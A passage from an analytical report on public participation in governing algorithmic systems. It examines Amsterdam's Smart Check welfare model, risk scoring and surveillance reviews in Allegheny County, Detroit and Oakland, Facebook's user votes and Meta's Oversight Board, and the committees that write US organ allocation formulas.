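After a veto, the city would have learned less. The May 2022 test showed that the first model was biased, and the comparison with caseworkers showed that the existing process was biased too. The pilot then showed that a correction that works in testing can fail on new applicants, which is useful to other cities considering the same technique. Nobody knew in 2022 that the pilot would fail. If Smart Check had worked as planned, a veto would have left recipients with more investigations and debts than necessary.

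A narrower veto, allowing the Participation Council to block live use but not research, would have avoided much of this loss. The city could still have run the May test, since it had no consequences for applicants, and could have tested the corrected model the same way on newer applications. That would probably have revealed the reversed bias before anyone faced an investigation because of it. The narrower veto wouldn't have satisfied members who objected to using personal data at all, and the city would have had to pay for the extra checks.

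Even a full veto would have left caseworkers in charge of screening, as the alderman's decision did. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that returning to the old process was also a decision, and that the old process is biased too. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates and says her group had always said so. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to work on other problems, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living and the constant demand for paperwork. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. The Participation Council could recommend any of these changes, but a veto over Smart Check would not have forced the city to make them.

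## Community review of risk-scoring and surveillance technology in Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland

Three American local governments took public input on similar systems under different rules. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania held meetings about a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. Detroit's city council heard public comment before it renewed a contract for police facial recognition. The city council in Oakland, California, can't legally approve surveillance technology until it has considered the advice of a privacy commission.

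Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, compare the three cases to explain why agencies so often consult people and then deploy a system largely unchanged. They argue that an agency can account only for the input it records, and that it records input in categories it chooses in advance, such as attendance, themes in the feedback and the number of meetings. A worry about data security fits these categories, but a demand not to deploy the system doesn't, nor does testimony that the system continues a history of the state policing poor or Black residents. They call this filtering the legibility trap, and they think it happens even when officials are sincere.

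The two researchers studied 22 public documents, including contracts, evaluations, ordinances, news reports and one community document for each case. They examined whose voice appears in each document, how it describes what people contributed, how it justifies the decision, and how prominently the community features. They also looked for things people had said elsewhere that the document omitted. This step matters most because it is the only one that compares the official account with something outside it. Both researchers coded every document and settled disagreements by discussion, but they didn't measure how often they agreed.

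### Who counted as the community in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has produced risk scores for families reported to Allegheny County's hotline for suspected maltreatment. Staff use the score when they decide whether to investigate. The county commissioned an ethical review and two evaluations and described its process as a model of responsible governance.

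In a public FAQ, Allegheny County called community engagement "a priority" and counted six meetings about the project, including three early ones with "key external stakeholders". According to Pandey and Saxena, the process evaluation lists those consulted as county staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The families whom the tool would score do not appear as participants in any of the documents.

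When people at the meetings discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families, presenters answered that it used only data the county already had. That may have reassured people, but it didn't address whether signs of poverty should count as signs of danger to a child. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that recorded the objection to treating poverty this way, even to reject it. Brown and colleagues had documented the objection in research with affected families, published in 2019. One of Brown's co-authors, Vaithianathan, was also the lead author of the 2017 report on developing the county's model, so at least one of the tool's developers knew of the objection by 2019.

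The documents can't establish everything that people said at the meetings or everyone who attended. An advocacy group might have objected to the use of poverty data, or a parent might have attended, without anyone writing it down. Pandey and Saxena chose documents over interviews because they wanted to study how agencies describe participation. That choice is reasonable for a claim about records, but they also conclude that the process filtered out basic objections before participation began, which is a claim about the meetings themselves.

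The county's ethical reviewers supported the tool because they thought that failing to use the most accurate available measure of risk would itself raise ethical problems. A less accurate guess may leave more children in danger and subject more families to needless investigations. But accuracy doesn't settle the objection about poverty. If officials watch poor families more closely, they will find more problems among them, and a model trained on the results could be accurate partly for that reason.

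The county's staff had more visible influence on outcomes than the meetings did. Pandey and Saxena cite a study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the rate of cases accepted for investigation. Staff reduced the gap to 9% by using their discretion over individual cases, a power the families didn't have.

### Detroit's facial recognition policy

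Detroit's police began using facial recognition in 2017 under a contract with the software company DataWorks Plus. Pandey and Saxena say the police signed it without public input or council approval. The claim about council approval is at best incomplete, because Hicks and White (2019) say in *Policy Division Memorandum on Policy Recommendations for Facial Recognition 307.5* that the city council later approved the contract. WWJ's *Detroit council OKs contract for controversial facial recognition software* also reports that the council approved the $1 million purchase before the police started using the software. The police may have signed first and sought approval afterwards.

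Hicks and White worked for the Board of Police Commissioners, which oversees the department. The police didn't send the board a proposed policy on facial recognition until January 2019. In June they withdrew it for "technical refinements" and said the next version would drop facial recognition on live video. They sent the revised policy in August.

The two drafts are good evidence that the plan changed, but not of why. The police gave a technical reason, but a civil rights coalition was opposing the technology, and the board's staff were noting residents' concerns at its weekly meetings. In their September memo, Hicks and White recommended limiting searches to serious violent crimes and home invasions, and stating that a match is not enough for an arrest. They also recommended bans on live video, predictive analytics and use for immigration enforcement.

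Pandey and Saxena describe Detroit as a formal process that "produced no change". The memo, which isn't among their 22 documents, complicates that description. This official document contains demands that would have constrained the police considerably, and the police had already conceded one of them. However, none of its 23 recommendations was to stop using facial recognition altogether.

### The vote to renew the contract

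Detroit's facial recognition contract with DataWorks Plus expired in July 2020. The council postponed a vote on renewing it to allow more discussion with residents, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Detroit council approves contract to continue use of facial recognition software*. By then police had wrongly arrested at least two Black men after false matches. When the council met on 29 September, 32 people spoke, and WWJ reports that an overwhelming majority opposed the contract. One speaker, the activist Tawana Petty, said Detroit was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it.

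The council approved the contract six to three. James Tate, who voted for it, said victims of crime wanted "any and all tools" that might bring justice. Police said facial recognition was an investigative tool and never the only evidence for an arrest. They had used it 106 times, with 64 matches and 12 arrests, according to a police captain cited in Vice's *Detroit Extends Contract of Facial Recognition Program That Doesn’t Work*.

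Pandey and Saxena think Petty described a racial injustice and the council treated her testimony as one preference to weigh against the wishes of crime victims. Tate's answer fits that interpretation. But their source for the meeting is WDET's *Detroit City Council Approves Facial Recognition Contract Extension Despite Opposition*, a short radio station report that quotes Petty on race twice. A journalist's selection of quotes can't show what the council's minutes omitted or whether other members answered her. At least one member, Raquel Castañeda-López, shared Petty's concern. She voted against the contract and, according to Metro Times, called the technology "fundamentally flawed and racially biased".

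The council's limited power better explains why residents couldn't stop the system that day. The contract paid for maintenance and upgrades. Two days earlier, Ikonomova (2020), in *Detroit will continue to use facial recognition regardless of council vote*, reported that city and police officials said they could keep using the software whatever the council decided, because the city had bought it outright. If they were right, the council had a decision right over $219,984 of spending but not over facial recognition, so even a unanimous vote against the contract would not have given the speakers what they wanted.

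### Detroit's surveillance ordinance

In 2021 Detroit's city council unanimously passed the Community Input Over Government Surveillance ordinance, which civil rights groups had helped to draft. A department that wants surveillance technology must now publish a report on the technology's purpose, data and effects on civil liberties at least 14 days before the first meeting about it. The council must hear public comment before it votes. It may approve the purchase only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal safeguards civil rights, and that the technology won't have a disparate impact on any group.

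Departments can bypass these steps temporarily in "exigent circumstances", or emergencies. *Detroiters get oversight of surveillance technology*, from the local news site BridgeDetroit, reports that the ordinance doesn't define the term and lets police handle such cases in private. Petty had supported an earlier version but withdrew her support because she expected police to use the exception repeatedly. She said she was "beyond exhausted". Mary Sheffield, the council member who wrote the ordinance, acknowledged that it contained compromises but called it a step in the right direction, according to WXYZ's *Facial recognition controversy*.

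Pandey and Saxena focus on this exception, but another gap seems to have mattered more over the next two years. City lawyers argued that the ordinance didn't cover technology Detroit already used, which included most of its main surveillance systems. BridgeDetroit (2023) found that the council had approved a contract for police fingerprint scanners without a report, and couldn't find the required annual surveillance reports online. Publishing a report didn't always inform people either. Police published one ruling out the use of licence-plate readers for traffic enforcement, but nearly every resident who spoke in favour of the $5 million contract thought the cameras would reduce speeding.

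The ordinance did give residents a basis for a lawsuit. In 2022 the council approved two contracts for ShotSpotter, a network of sensors that detects gunfire. The police report went online on 28 September, one day after the council approved the first contract and after several meetings about both. A group of residents sued. The city's lawyer argued that the council could have approved the purchase even with "complete disregard for the ordinance", as quoted in BridgeDetroit's *Detroit's lawyer says City Council doesn't need to follow surveillance law*. A trial judge ruled for the city.

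In *Eagan v City of Detroit* (2025), the Michigan Court of Appeals found that the city had repeatedly broken the 14-day rule. It also narrowed the exemption for older technology, which now applies only if the council has approved an earlier version under the ordinance. The court held that plaintiffs living under the sensors could sue because the surveillance affected them differently from other residents. This gave some affected residents legal standing, which none of the consultations in Allegheny County had given families.

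But the ruling came three years after the council approved the contracts, and the judges didn't cancel them. According to BridgeDetroit (2025), they thought it was "not at all clear" that the violation had any remedy, and left the question to the lower court. The larger contract ran until 30 June 2026. A right to be informed before a decision is much weaker if a city can violate it and still keep the technology it bought.

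### How Oakland's review works

Oakland created its Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016 after residents organised against a surveillance centre at the city's port. The commission has nine seats, one each for the seven council districts, the citywide council seat and the mayor. It became part of the approval process when the council passed a surveillance ordinance, which it amended in 2021. The process works as follows:

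1. A city department that wants new surveillance technology takes the proposal to the commission. The police also need a new use policy to expand some existing systems.
2. The commission reviews the proposal in public and votes on a recommendation.
3. The city council considers the recommendation. It may approve the proposal only if it also finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil rights and liberties are protected.
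4. The council votes, and it can approve something the commission opposed.
5. The department reports on the technology every year, and the commission reviews the report.

ACLU of Northern California's *Oakland Becomes Latest Municipality to Reclaim Local Control Over Surveillance Technologies* describes the technology as subject to "review and approval" by both bodies, which overstates the commission's power because it can't veto anything. Its advice is L1 on the Democracy Levels scale, except that the ordinance, rather than city officials, determines when the commission gives it.

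A commission also needs information and time. Secure Justice, an advocacy group, sued in 2021, alleging that the police and the City Attorney's Office had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested. Pandey and Saxena say the system was failing because the nine volunteers had no full-time staff to get information from city departments. Two of the nine seats were vacant in November 2025, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2025). In June 2026, five members voted to accept a report on police requests for footage from cameras aimed at illegal dumping, and the draft minutes record no discussion.

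### The dispute over licence-plate cameras

Oakland has about 290 Flock Safety cameras that scan licence plates and alert police to stolen or wanted vehicles. Police can also search the data to trace a vehicle's past movements. In 2025 the police asked for a new policy that would let them add video from privately owned cameras. The city's privacy commission voted 4–2 in October to recommend that the council reject it, according to Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*.

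Opponents feared that the data would reach immigration authorities, since police in other states had reportedly searched Flock's system for those agencies. Oakland's police replied that state and city law already barred them from sharing data with federal agencies. They also argued that the cameras could help make up for a falling number of officers.

On 18 November a council committee considered a $2 million contract with Flock. More than 100 people signed up to speak, most of them against it, and the committee split 2–2 (Oakland North, *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract*, 2025). Another committee sent the proposal to the full council anyway. In December the council approved a two-year contract 7–1 (Hoodline, *Oakland City Council Approves $2M Contract with Flock Safety Amid Privacy Concerns*, 2025).

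The council overruled the commission on the main question but attached conditions. A summary by the news aggregator Particle News, *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network*, lists a ban on sharing data with immigration authorities, two separate approvals for any new data-sharing, quarterly independent audits, and a request for competing bids within 18 months. The ban partly repeats what the police said was already law, but the audits and the request for bids go beyond that.

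The opposition probably influenced these conditions. Two council members had voted against the contract in committee, but only one voted against it in December, so at least one changed sides, perhaps because of the conditions. The commission's contribution is harder to isolate, because residents were pressing for the same things, two commissioners had resigned, and one of them was suing the police. But the commission had formally argued against the plan before the council discussed it, and the council had to consider those arguments.

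The commission kept its place in the process after the council overruled its recommendation. In June 2026 the police brought it a revised licence-plate policy, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026). One overruled recommendation doesn't show how often the council follows the commission's advice. Measuring that would require comparing all the commission's recommendations with the council's votes, and counting the proposals that departments rewrote or dropped before the council saw them.

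### Does the theory explain the three cases?

The legibility trap does not explain the Flock dispute well. The commission voted to recommend against the contract, and the council approved it anyway. Amsterdam also had its Participation Council's written objection to Smart Check and carried on. In both cases, the authorities had recorded the objection, but they disagreed with it and were free to overrule it. Even in Detroit, officials documented opposition to the contract, according to Pandey and Saxena.

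The evidence better fits a more modest version of the theory, that incomplete official accounts make it easier for an agency to claim public support and harder for outsiders to check whether advice changed anything. An account can record that people objected but leave out why. It can also give the number of meetings but leave out what anyone said, and Allegheny County's FAQ did this. It doesn't follow that a fuller record would have changed the decision.

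To their credit, Pandey and Saxena say they would accept as disproof a single case in which good participatory design, without outside legal authority, gave a community genuine accountability over a public AI system already in use. Such a case would test whether communities need legal power, but not whether agencies filter what they record. The word "genuine" also leaves room to reject an inconvenient example. And they treat Oakland's partial success as a clarification of the theory, so it is hard to say what result in Oakland would have counted against it.

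Three cases can show that a mechanism exists and what forms it takes, but not how common it is or whether it is the main reason participation fails. Pandey and Saxena reply that they chose the cases for their differences, not to represent all agencies, and that James Scott's theory of how states simplify what they govern supports the general claim. The cases then only illustrate that claim. Pandey and Saxena acknowledge that all three are American places with organised opposition, and that the theory is untested elsewhere.

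Researchers could test the filtering claim directly using recordings of public hearings. They could sort every comment into suggestions about details, demands for limits and demands not to deploy the technology, then check how many of each appeared in the minutes and staff reports. If demands not to deploy appeared at the same rate as suggestions about details, that would count against the claim. Researchers could repeat this across the 25 places that had passed surveillance ordinances of this kind by 2021, and compare them with similar places that hadn't.

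The same comparison could test Pandey and Saxena's explanation for Oakland's partial success. They credit four features: a binding power to refuse, an oversight body independent of the police, a requirement that the agency justify its request, and annual reporting. However, the elected council holds the power to refuse, not the commission. Detroit's ordinance also requires a council vote, a justification from the department and annual reports, yet the city bought ShotSpotter before residents had the information they were entitled to. The main advantage of Oakland's written rules is a separate commission that must give its view before the council votes, but that commission depends on the police for much of its information.

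## Meta: user votes, the Oversight Board and community forums

Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook let its users vote on its policies and promised to follow the result if enough of them took part. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, later gave a board of appointed experts the power to make binding decisions on individual posts. More recently, it has convened representative groups to advise it on AI.

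### How the votes worked

In early 2009 Facebook changed its terms in a way that let it keep using people's information indefinitely after they left the site. *A Democracy called Facebook?*, a study of Facebook's user votes by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, reports that the company backed down after users and privacy organisations protested. On 26 February Facebook (2009) announced that users could comment on its draft policies and then vote on them. The result would bind the company if more than 30% of active users voted.

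After the first vote, a proposal went to a vote only if it attracted 7,000 comments. Two of the next 11 proposals did. Users could therefore force a vote the company hadn't planned, which none of the people Anthropic or OpenAI consulted could do.

The votes had a narrow scope. Facebook kept control over when and how it released products, and users had to accept or reject a policy document as a whole. In December 2012, a single ballot covered new message filters, combining Instagram and Facebook data, and ending user votes.

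The counts below come from Ortutay's *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall* (2009), Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) and *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) by Elliot Schrage, who was Facebook's vice-president for communications and public policy.

| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New terms of use | Revised terms and data policy | Further revisions, including an end to voting |
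| Users | About 200 million | About 900 million | About 1.06 billion |
| Votes needed to bind Facebook | About 60 million | About 270 million | About 318 million |
| Votes received | Over 600,000 | 342,632 | 668,872 |
| Turnout | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| Result | 74% in favour | 87% against | 88% against |
| Facebook's decision | Adopted the proposal | Adopted the proposal | Adopted the proposal |

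No vote came close to the threshold for binding the company. In 2009, when users supported the new terms, Facebook said it would ignore the threshold and treat the result as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). In 2012, when users twice voted against its proposals, Facebook applied the threshold and adopted them anyway. The rules allowed this because Facebook could choose whether to follow an advisory vote. But it got the policy it wanted each time, and nothing suggests that any of the three votes changed its decision.

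Facebook gave reasons for overruling the voters. In June 2012 it said the new policies gave people more information about how it protected their data, and that regulators and privacy groups had welcomed them. In December, Schrage pointed out that less than 1% of users had voted. He also said Facebook had already clarified how it shared information with its affiliates and how its privacy controls worked, in response to comments and talks with regulators.

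### Would a lower threshold have helped?

In *Facebook Isn’t–and Shouldn’t Be–A Democracy*, the law professor Goldman (2012) estimated that the 30% threshold was at least 30 times too high. By his rule of thumb, fewer than 1% of users read any website's privacy policy, so he reasoned that 30% would never vote on one. He suspected that Facebook had always intended the votes as "democracy theater".

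He was right that a 30% threshold was hopeless, but even 1% wouldn't have made any of these votes binding. In December 2012 it would have required about 10.6 million votes, nearly 16 times as many as Facebook received. Even in 2009, when turnout was highest, users would have needed about three times as many votes as they cast.

This kind of turnout threshold can reward people for not voting, even though it has the reasonable aim of stopping a small, determined group from deciding for everyone. Suppose 29% of users vote against a policy and 2% vote for it. Turnout is 31%, so the vote is binding and the policy fails. If the 2% who support it stay at home, turnout falls to 29%, the vote becomes advisory, and Facebook can adopt the policy.

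Facebook could have avoided this problem by counting only the votes against a proposal and promising to drop it if 15% of users opposed it. Under the 30% rule, slightly more than 15% of users could already defeat a proposal if turnout only just met the threshold. With a billion users, opponents would still have needed 150 million votes.

Better publicity might also have raised turnout. Facebook said it had publicised the June vote through news feeds and advertisements, but Silicon Republic reported complaints that most users didn't know about it. In December Facebook also emailed users, but some later wrote that the email had gone to spam or that they had found it a day after voting closed.

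Engelmann and colleagues note that Facebook knew how to raise turnout. An experiment on 61 million users during the 2010 US congressional elections had shown that messages on the site could get more people to vote, especially when users saw that their friends had voted. Facebook didn't use such messages for its own votes. They might have brought in many more voters, but turnout in December would have had to rise about 475-fold for the result to bind the company.

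The small number of participants would have mattered less if Facebook had chosen them at random. A random sample of 1,000 people can usually measure the views of a billion to within about three percentage points, if most of those invited take part. The December voters selected themselves, so their 88% is weak evidence of what most users wanted, but it doesn't follow that users who didn't vote agreed with Facebook.

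### Why Facebook ended the votes

Facebook's main complaint was that the rule that 7,000 comments would trigger a vote encouraged people to post many comments instead of good ones (Schrage, 2012, *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*). There was some truth in this. The privacy activist Max Schrems had set up a website to collect enough comments to force the June vote. When Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments from around the final vote, they found many copied texts, including mistaken claims about who owned users' data.

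Posting copies of the same comment was a sensible response to a rule that counted comments. Facebook could have kept the vote and replaced that rule with a petition, which needs only signatures. Instead it abolished the vote and kept the comments, even though its complaint had been about the comments.

Facebook had also grown, and it now answered to more regulators. *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (Schrage), which opened the June vote, listed a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission that required regular privacy audits, an audit by Ireland's data protection commissioner, and the company's new obligations as a publicly traded company. The regulators probably had more influence than the voters. Silicon Republic reported that the June changes were partly a response to the Irish audit. But regulators enforce the law, and users may object to a policy that is legal.

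Goldman's more basic objection to the votes was that most users didn't want to run a website and would rather have one that worked well. In his view, settings that each person can change give users more power than a vote does, and competition from other sites is the next best thing. He added that Facebook was bad at offering such settings and faced too little competition.

This is a good argument about matters that affect only the person choosing, such as whether Facebook may use someone's name in an advertisement. It works less well for rules on how users treat one another, because no setting on your account can stop other people from reading an insult about you. Ovadya and colleagues similarly would leave most choices to individuals but see a case for collective decisions when a choice has serious effects on others.

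Facebook's users seem to have had the most influence before they had a vote. The protests of early 2009 made the company withdraw its new terms. Under the replacement terms, users owned what they posted, and Facebook's permission to use it ended when they deleted it. Facebook said it drafted these terms to address complaints from an online group that two of the protesters, Julius Harper and Anne Kathrine Yojana Petterøe, ran jointly with the company. The original plan, the objection and the change are all known in this case.

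The influence of the later comments is disputed. By June 2012 Facebook said it had processed more than 150,000 comments and made dozens of substantive changes in response, but Engelmann and colleagues concluded that comments appeared to have little or no influence. Neither compares the drafts with the final policies. Facebook published both, so a comparison would be the obvious way to settle the matter.

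### What the Oversight Board can decide

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Its members are appointed experts, and users don't elect them. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*, the co-chairs have joined the managers of the company that handles the Board's strategy, budget and operations. That gives them more control over the Board's spending, but Meta still funds it.

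The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes three kinds of ruling, all binding. In each, the Board asks whether Meta followed its own policies, values and human rights commitments. Standard decisions are in-depth reviews, expedited decisions deal quickly with urgent situations, and summary decisions examine cases in which Meta changed its mind after the Board had selected them. These last cases are good evidence that the Board can influence Meta without overruling it, because the prospect of a review was enough to make the company reconsider.

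In 2026 the Board used its binding power to overturn Meta's decision on a sexualised video made with AI. But such a ruling decides what happens to a particular post, and the Board can only recommend changes to the policy behind the decision. Meta has legally committed to carry out the rulings but can disregard the recommendations, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains.

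### Counting the Board's recommendations

In its 2024 report, the Board said it had made 317 recommendations since 2021, and that 74% were "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". The 74% is not a success rate, because it includes work that may never be finished and work Meta was already doing, for which the Board can't take credit.

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) states that the Board assesses implementation with its own method and requires proof from Meta. By that method, Meta accepted and implemented many more recommendations than it rejected in every quarter of 2024.

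Meta reports that it had responded to 326 recommendations from the Oversight Board by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). The report's appendix has 89 entries with updates on individual recommendations for the second half of the year. Meta marks 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long term, and says it will give no further updates on the other two.

"Complete" doesn't always mean that Meta did what the Board asked. The Board often states how it will judge whether Meta has carried out a recommendation, so outsiders can compare this test with Meta's answer:

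- The Board wanted researchers who had used CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, to get access to its replacement within three weeks of applying. Its test required a full list of former users and the time each had waited. Meta improved the application process but refused to share the list, citing privacy.
- The Board wanted the replacement to be at least as useful as CrowdTangle. Its test was a survey in which at least 75% of researchers and other users thought they could reasonably continue their work. Meta described new features and feedback from users, but no such survey.
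- The Board wanted a separate section in Meta's enforcement reports on governments' requests to remove health misinformation. Meta pointed to its existing reports and acknowledged that they don't single out every request of this kind.

Meta marked all three complete but also labelled them "implementing in part", so it didn't claim to have done everything. Anyone who counted only the completed entries would still overestimate the Board's influence.

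Other recommendations did change what users see. Turner reports that Meta made its notices more specific for posts it removes after a government says they break local law. Over one year, the share of affected users who received a notice rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram, and it is now close to 100% for posts restricted under local law. The change is modest but useful to someone who wants to know why a post disappeared.

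### The altered video of President Biden

One of the Board's main AI cases concerned a video of President Biden edited to make him appear to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. In February 2024 the Board upheld Meta's decision to leave the video on Facebook, but recommended that Meta label altered content more widely. Later that year Meta began labelling content that AI had created or altered, and the Board lists this among the results of its work.

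The binding part of this decision left the video where it was. The recommendation, which Meta could have ignored, matches a policy that now applies to a huge number of posts. Advice can evidently accompany a much larger change than a binding ruling on one post makes.

The Board's role in causing the change is less certain. Labels were a popular idea at the time, including with Taiwan's citizen panel, and Meta might have introduced them anyway. The Board may have had more effect on Meta's choice between labelling misleading videos and removing them, since the Board argued that labels inform people without unduly restricting speech.

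### The hate-speech rules of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hate speech. It dropped restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and on calling women "household objects or property", according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Meta also decided to focus its automated systems on serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, and to stop scanning proactively for less severe ones.

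Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the old approach had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship". That is a legitimate worry, because an automated filter that looks for more violations will usually also remove more harmless posts. But he gave no examples or error rates, so outsiders couldn't tell how many wrongful removals the change would prevent or how much more abuse people would see.

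The Board responded in April with 17 recommendations, including better enforcement of the rules on bullying and harassment, but it had no power to restore the old rules. Its binding rulings could only partly make up for this, because it judges posts partly by Meta's own policies. When Meta permits a kind of insult, the Board loses one of its grounds for ordering the company to remove such posts. It can still order their removal based on Meta's human rights commitments, but only one post at a time.

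The people with the most to lose from this change had no vote on the Board, and the old user votes might not have protected them either, because gay users are a minority and a majority of Facebook's users could have approved the new rules. A body that represents affected people would need seats for the groups that a rule exposes to abuse. Neither a general vote nor a board of experts guarantees this.

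Meta sometimes asks the Board about policy before it acts. In November 2025 the Board accepted Meta's request for advice on expanding Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts, beyond the United States. Turner says the Board was to advise on what Meta should consider in the international rollout, so Meta was mostly asking how to expand the programme rather than whether to. The Board had earlier recommended that Meta keep testing whether the notes work as well as outside fact-checkers. At the end of 2025 Meta was still "assessing feasibility".

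In December 2025, the Board looked back on its first five years and acknowledged "frustrations and moments when hoped-for impact did not materialize". Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told reporters that moderation on Meta's platforms had got worse since the Board began. Even if he is right, the Board may have kept it from getting worse still. But with a veto over policy, the Board could have blocked the January changes, so its limited powers affected the outcome in at least that case.

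### Community Forums

Meta's Community Forums consult ordinary people again, but without a binding vote. A 2023 forum discussed generative AI, and later forums, in which other companies took part, discussed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user). Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta's AI research lab, describe the forums as intended to be representative. They classify the forums as L1, like the Oversight Board's policy advice, because the results only inform Meta's policies and products.

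A forum avoids the worst problem of the user votes because it doesn't need hundreds of millions of people to take part. It also gives participants a chance to learn about a question before they answer it, whereas Facebook's voters had a week to judge long legal documents. But Facebook had promised to obey its voters under a stated condition, while Meta has kept the final decision for itself with the forums, whatever the participants conclude and however many agree.

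That makes the old excuse of low turnout harder to use. If Meta trusts a forum to represent the public, it could promise to let one decide a narrow question, such as whether an AI agent must ask permission before spending a user's money. The other companies could make the same promise, so none would have to worry about losing customers to a competitor with a looser rule.

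## Patients on the committees that write organ allocation formulas

When someone in the United States donates an organ after death, a formula ranks the patients who could receive it. People choose the formula's rules and publish them, so it isn't AI, but they still have to decide, for example, whether a patient who will soon die without a transplant should come before one who would live longer with it. Patients, donors and their families hold seats on the board that approves the formula, so they can vote on it, whereas Amsterdam's welfare recipients had only the right to advise.

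### Who decides

Congress passed the National Organ Transplant Act in 1984, shortly after a new drug made transplants between strangers practical. The act called for a computerised system to match organs with patients. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) as the non-profit that maintains the software.

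A change to the rules starts in the committee for the organ concerned. The committee usually asks a separate research body, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, to simulate the options. It then publishes a proposal for public comment, revises it and sends it to the network's board for a vote. Federal regulations limit what the board can approve. According to *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), a briefing for the board, a policy must rank patients by medical urgency, avoid futile transplants and promote access, and it can consider where patients live only as far as such aims require. Staff from the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the network, also attend committee meetings.

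David Robinson, who studies how governments use algorithms, reports that transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their relatives held at least a quarter of the board's seats under the bylaws in force around the end of 2020. A quarter isn't enough to pass or block a proposal by simple majority. On a board of 40 with ten such members, the ten would need 11 of the other 30 votes to pass a proposal, and 21 of those 30 could pass one without them. Employees with a minority of seats on a company board have the same problem.

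### Ranking kidney patients by years of life gained

Until 2014 the kidney formula ranked patients mainly by their time on the waiting list. Although this seemed fair, long-lasting kidneys often went to patients with few years left to live, while younger patients got kidneys that would fail and need replacing. The board ordered a review in 2003, and a year later told the reviewers to consider ranking patients by how much they would benefit.

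The resulting idea, "life years from transplant" (LYFT), was to rank patients by how much longer each was estimated to live with a transplant than without one. The network presented it at a public forum in Dallas on 8 February 2007. About 200 people attended in person and 150 remotely, according to Transplant Headquarters' *Kidney Allocation and Age* (2007), a blog post. The Sun Journal (2007) reported a projection that patients would live an extra 11,457 years in total.

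Much of this gain would have come from shifting transplants from older patients to younger ones. In the simulation Robinson describes, the share of transplants going to people in their twenties tripled, and the share going to people over 50 fell by about half.

Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, was the first speaker in Dallas who was neither a doctor nor a PhD. He argued that the proposal would punish him for looking after himself, because he would need a kidney later in life than someone who hadn't. His daughters had inherited the disease and could face the same penalty. Nobody could have learned of this objection from the simulation, which measured years of life and not why a patient came to need a kidney late.

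A 51-year-old transplant patient quoted in Medical Xpress (2007) also objected that the plan valued the lives of people in their thirties above his own. A transplant surgeon warned in the same report that the policy could weaken public trust and reduce donations.

Robinson says the network abandoned the attempt to maximise life years after Grawe's appeal, but the network's documents show that it moved away from the idea more slowly. In September 2008, more than a year and a half after Dallas, the network was still considering LYFT as one of three parts of a combined score (OPTN, 2008), and it discussed these ideas at another forum in January 2009. Robinson may still be right that nobody tried again to rank patients by life years alone.

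Accounts of why LYFT failed also differ. Robinson says the committee rejected it because of its effect on older patients. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) attributes the failure to complexity. A patient's rank could change sharply from one kidney to the next, so hospitals wouldn't know whose medical tests to keep up to date. Many surgeons also had doubts. Freeman, Matas and colleagues, in *Moving kidney allocation forward*, gave the American Society of Transplant Surgeons' view that there was no clear agreement on making life years the main criterion. Patients like Grawe probably helped defeat LYFT, but they had professional allies who opposed it for their own reasons.

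### Age matching and the legal objection

The next idea was age matching, which participants at the 2009 forum recommended as a simpler approach. They included patient organisations as well as professional societies. In February 2011 the kidney committee asked for comments on a plan to offer 80% of kidneys first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. The other 20%, the kidneys likely to last longest, would go first to the 20% of patients expected to live longest.

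Robinson describes this plan as changing which kidney people got but not their chance of getting one. But the committee estimated that the plan would shift more than 1,100 kidneys from older patients to those aged 50 and under (American Medical News, 2011). Lainie Friedman Ross, a medical ethicist, called this discrimination against older people. Formica, a doctor who defended the plan, replied that it would be ageist to deny a younger person the younger kidney and condemn them to a second transplant. His argument supports giving young patients longer-lasting kidneys, but not giving older patients fewer kidneys overall.

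The committee received 264 comments. Andreoni (2011), in *Kidney Transplantation Committee Update*, told the board that transplant professionals were more likely to support the plan than patients, their families or the general public. Organisations divided similarly. Andreoni, who chaired the committee, thought there was still confusion about which kidneys older patients would receive. One of his slides listed zero comments under the heading "Plausible New Suggestions". At the end of June 2011 the committee was still "moving forward" with developing the policy, though it promised to work more closely with patient organisations.

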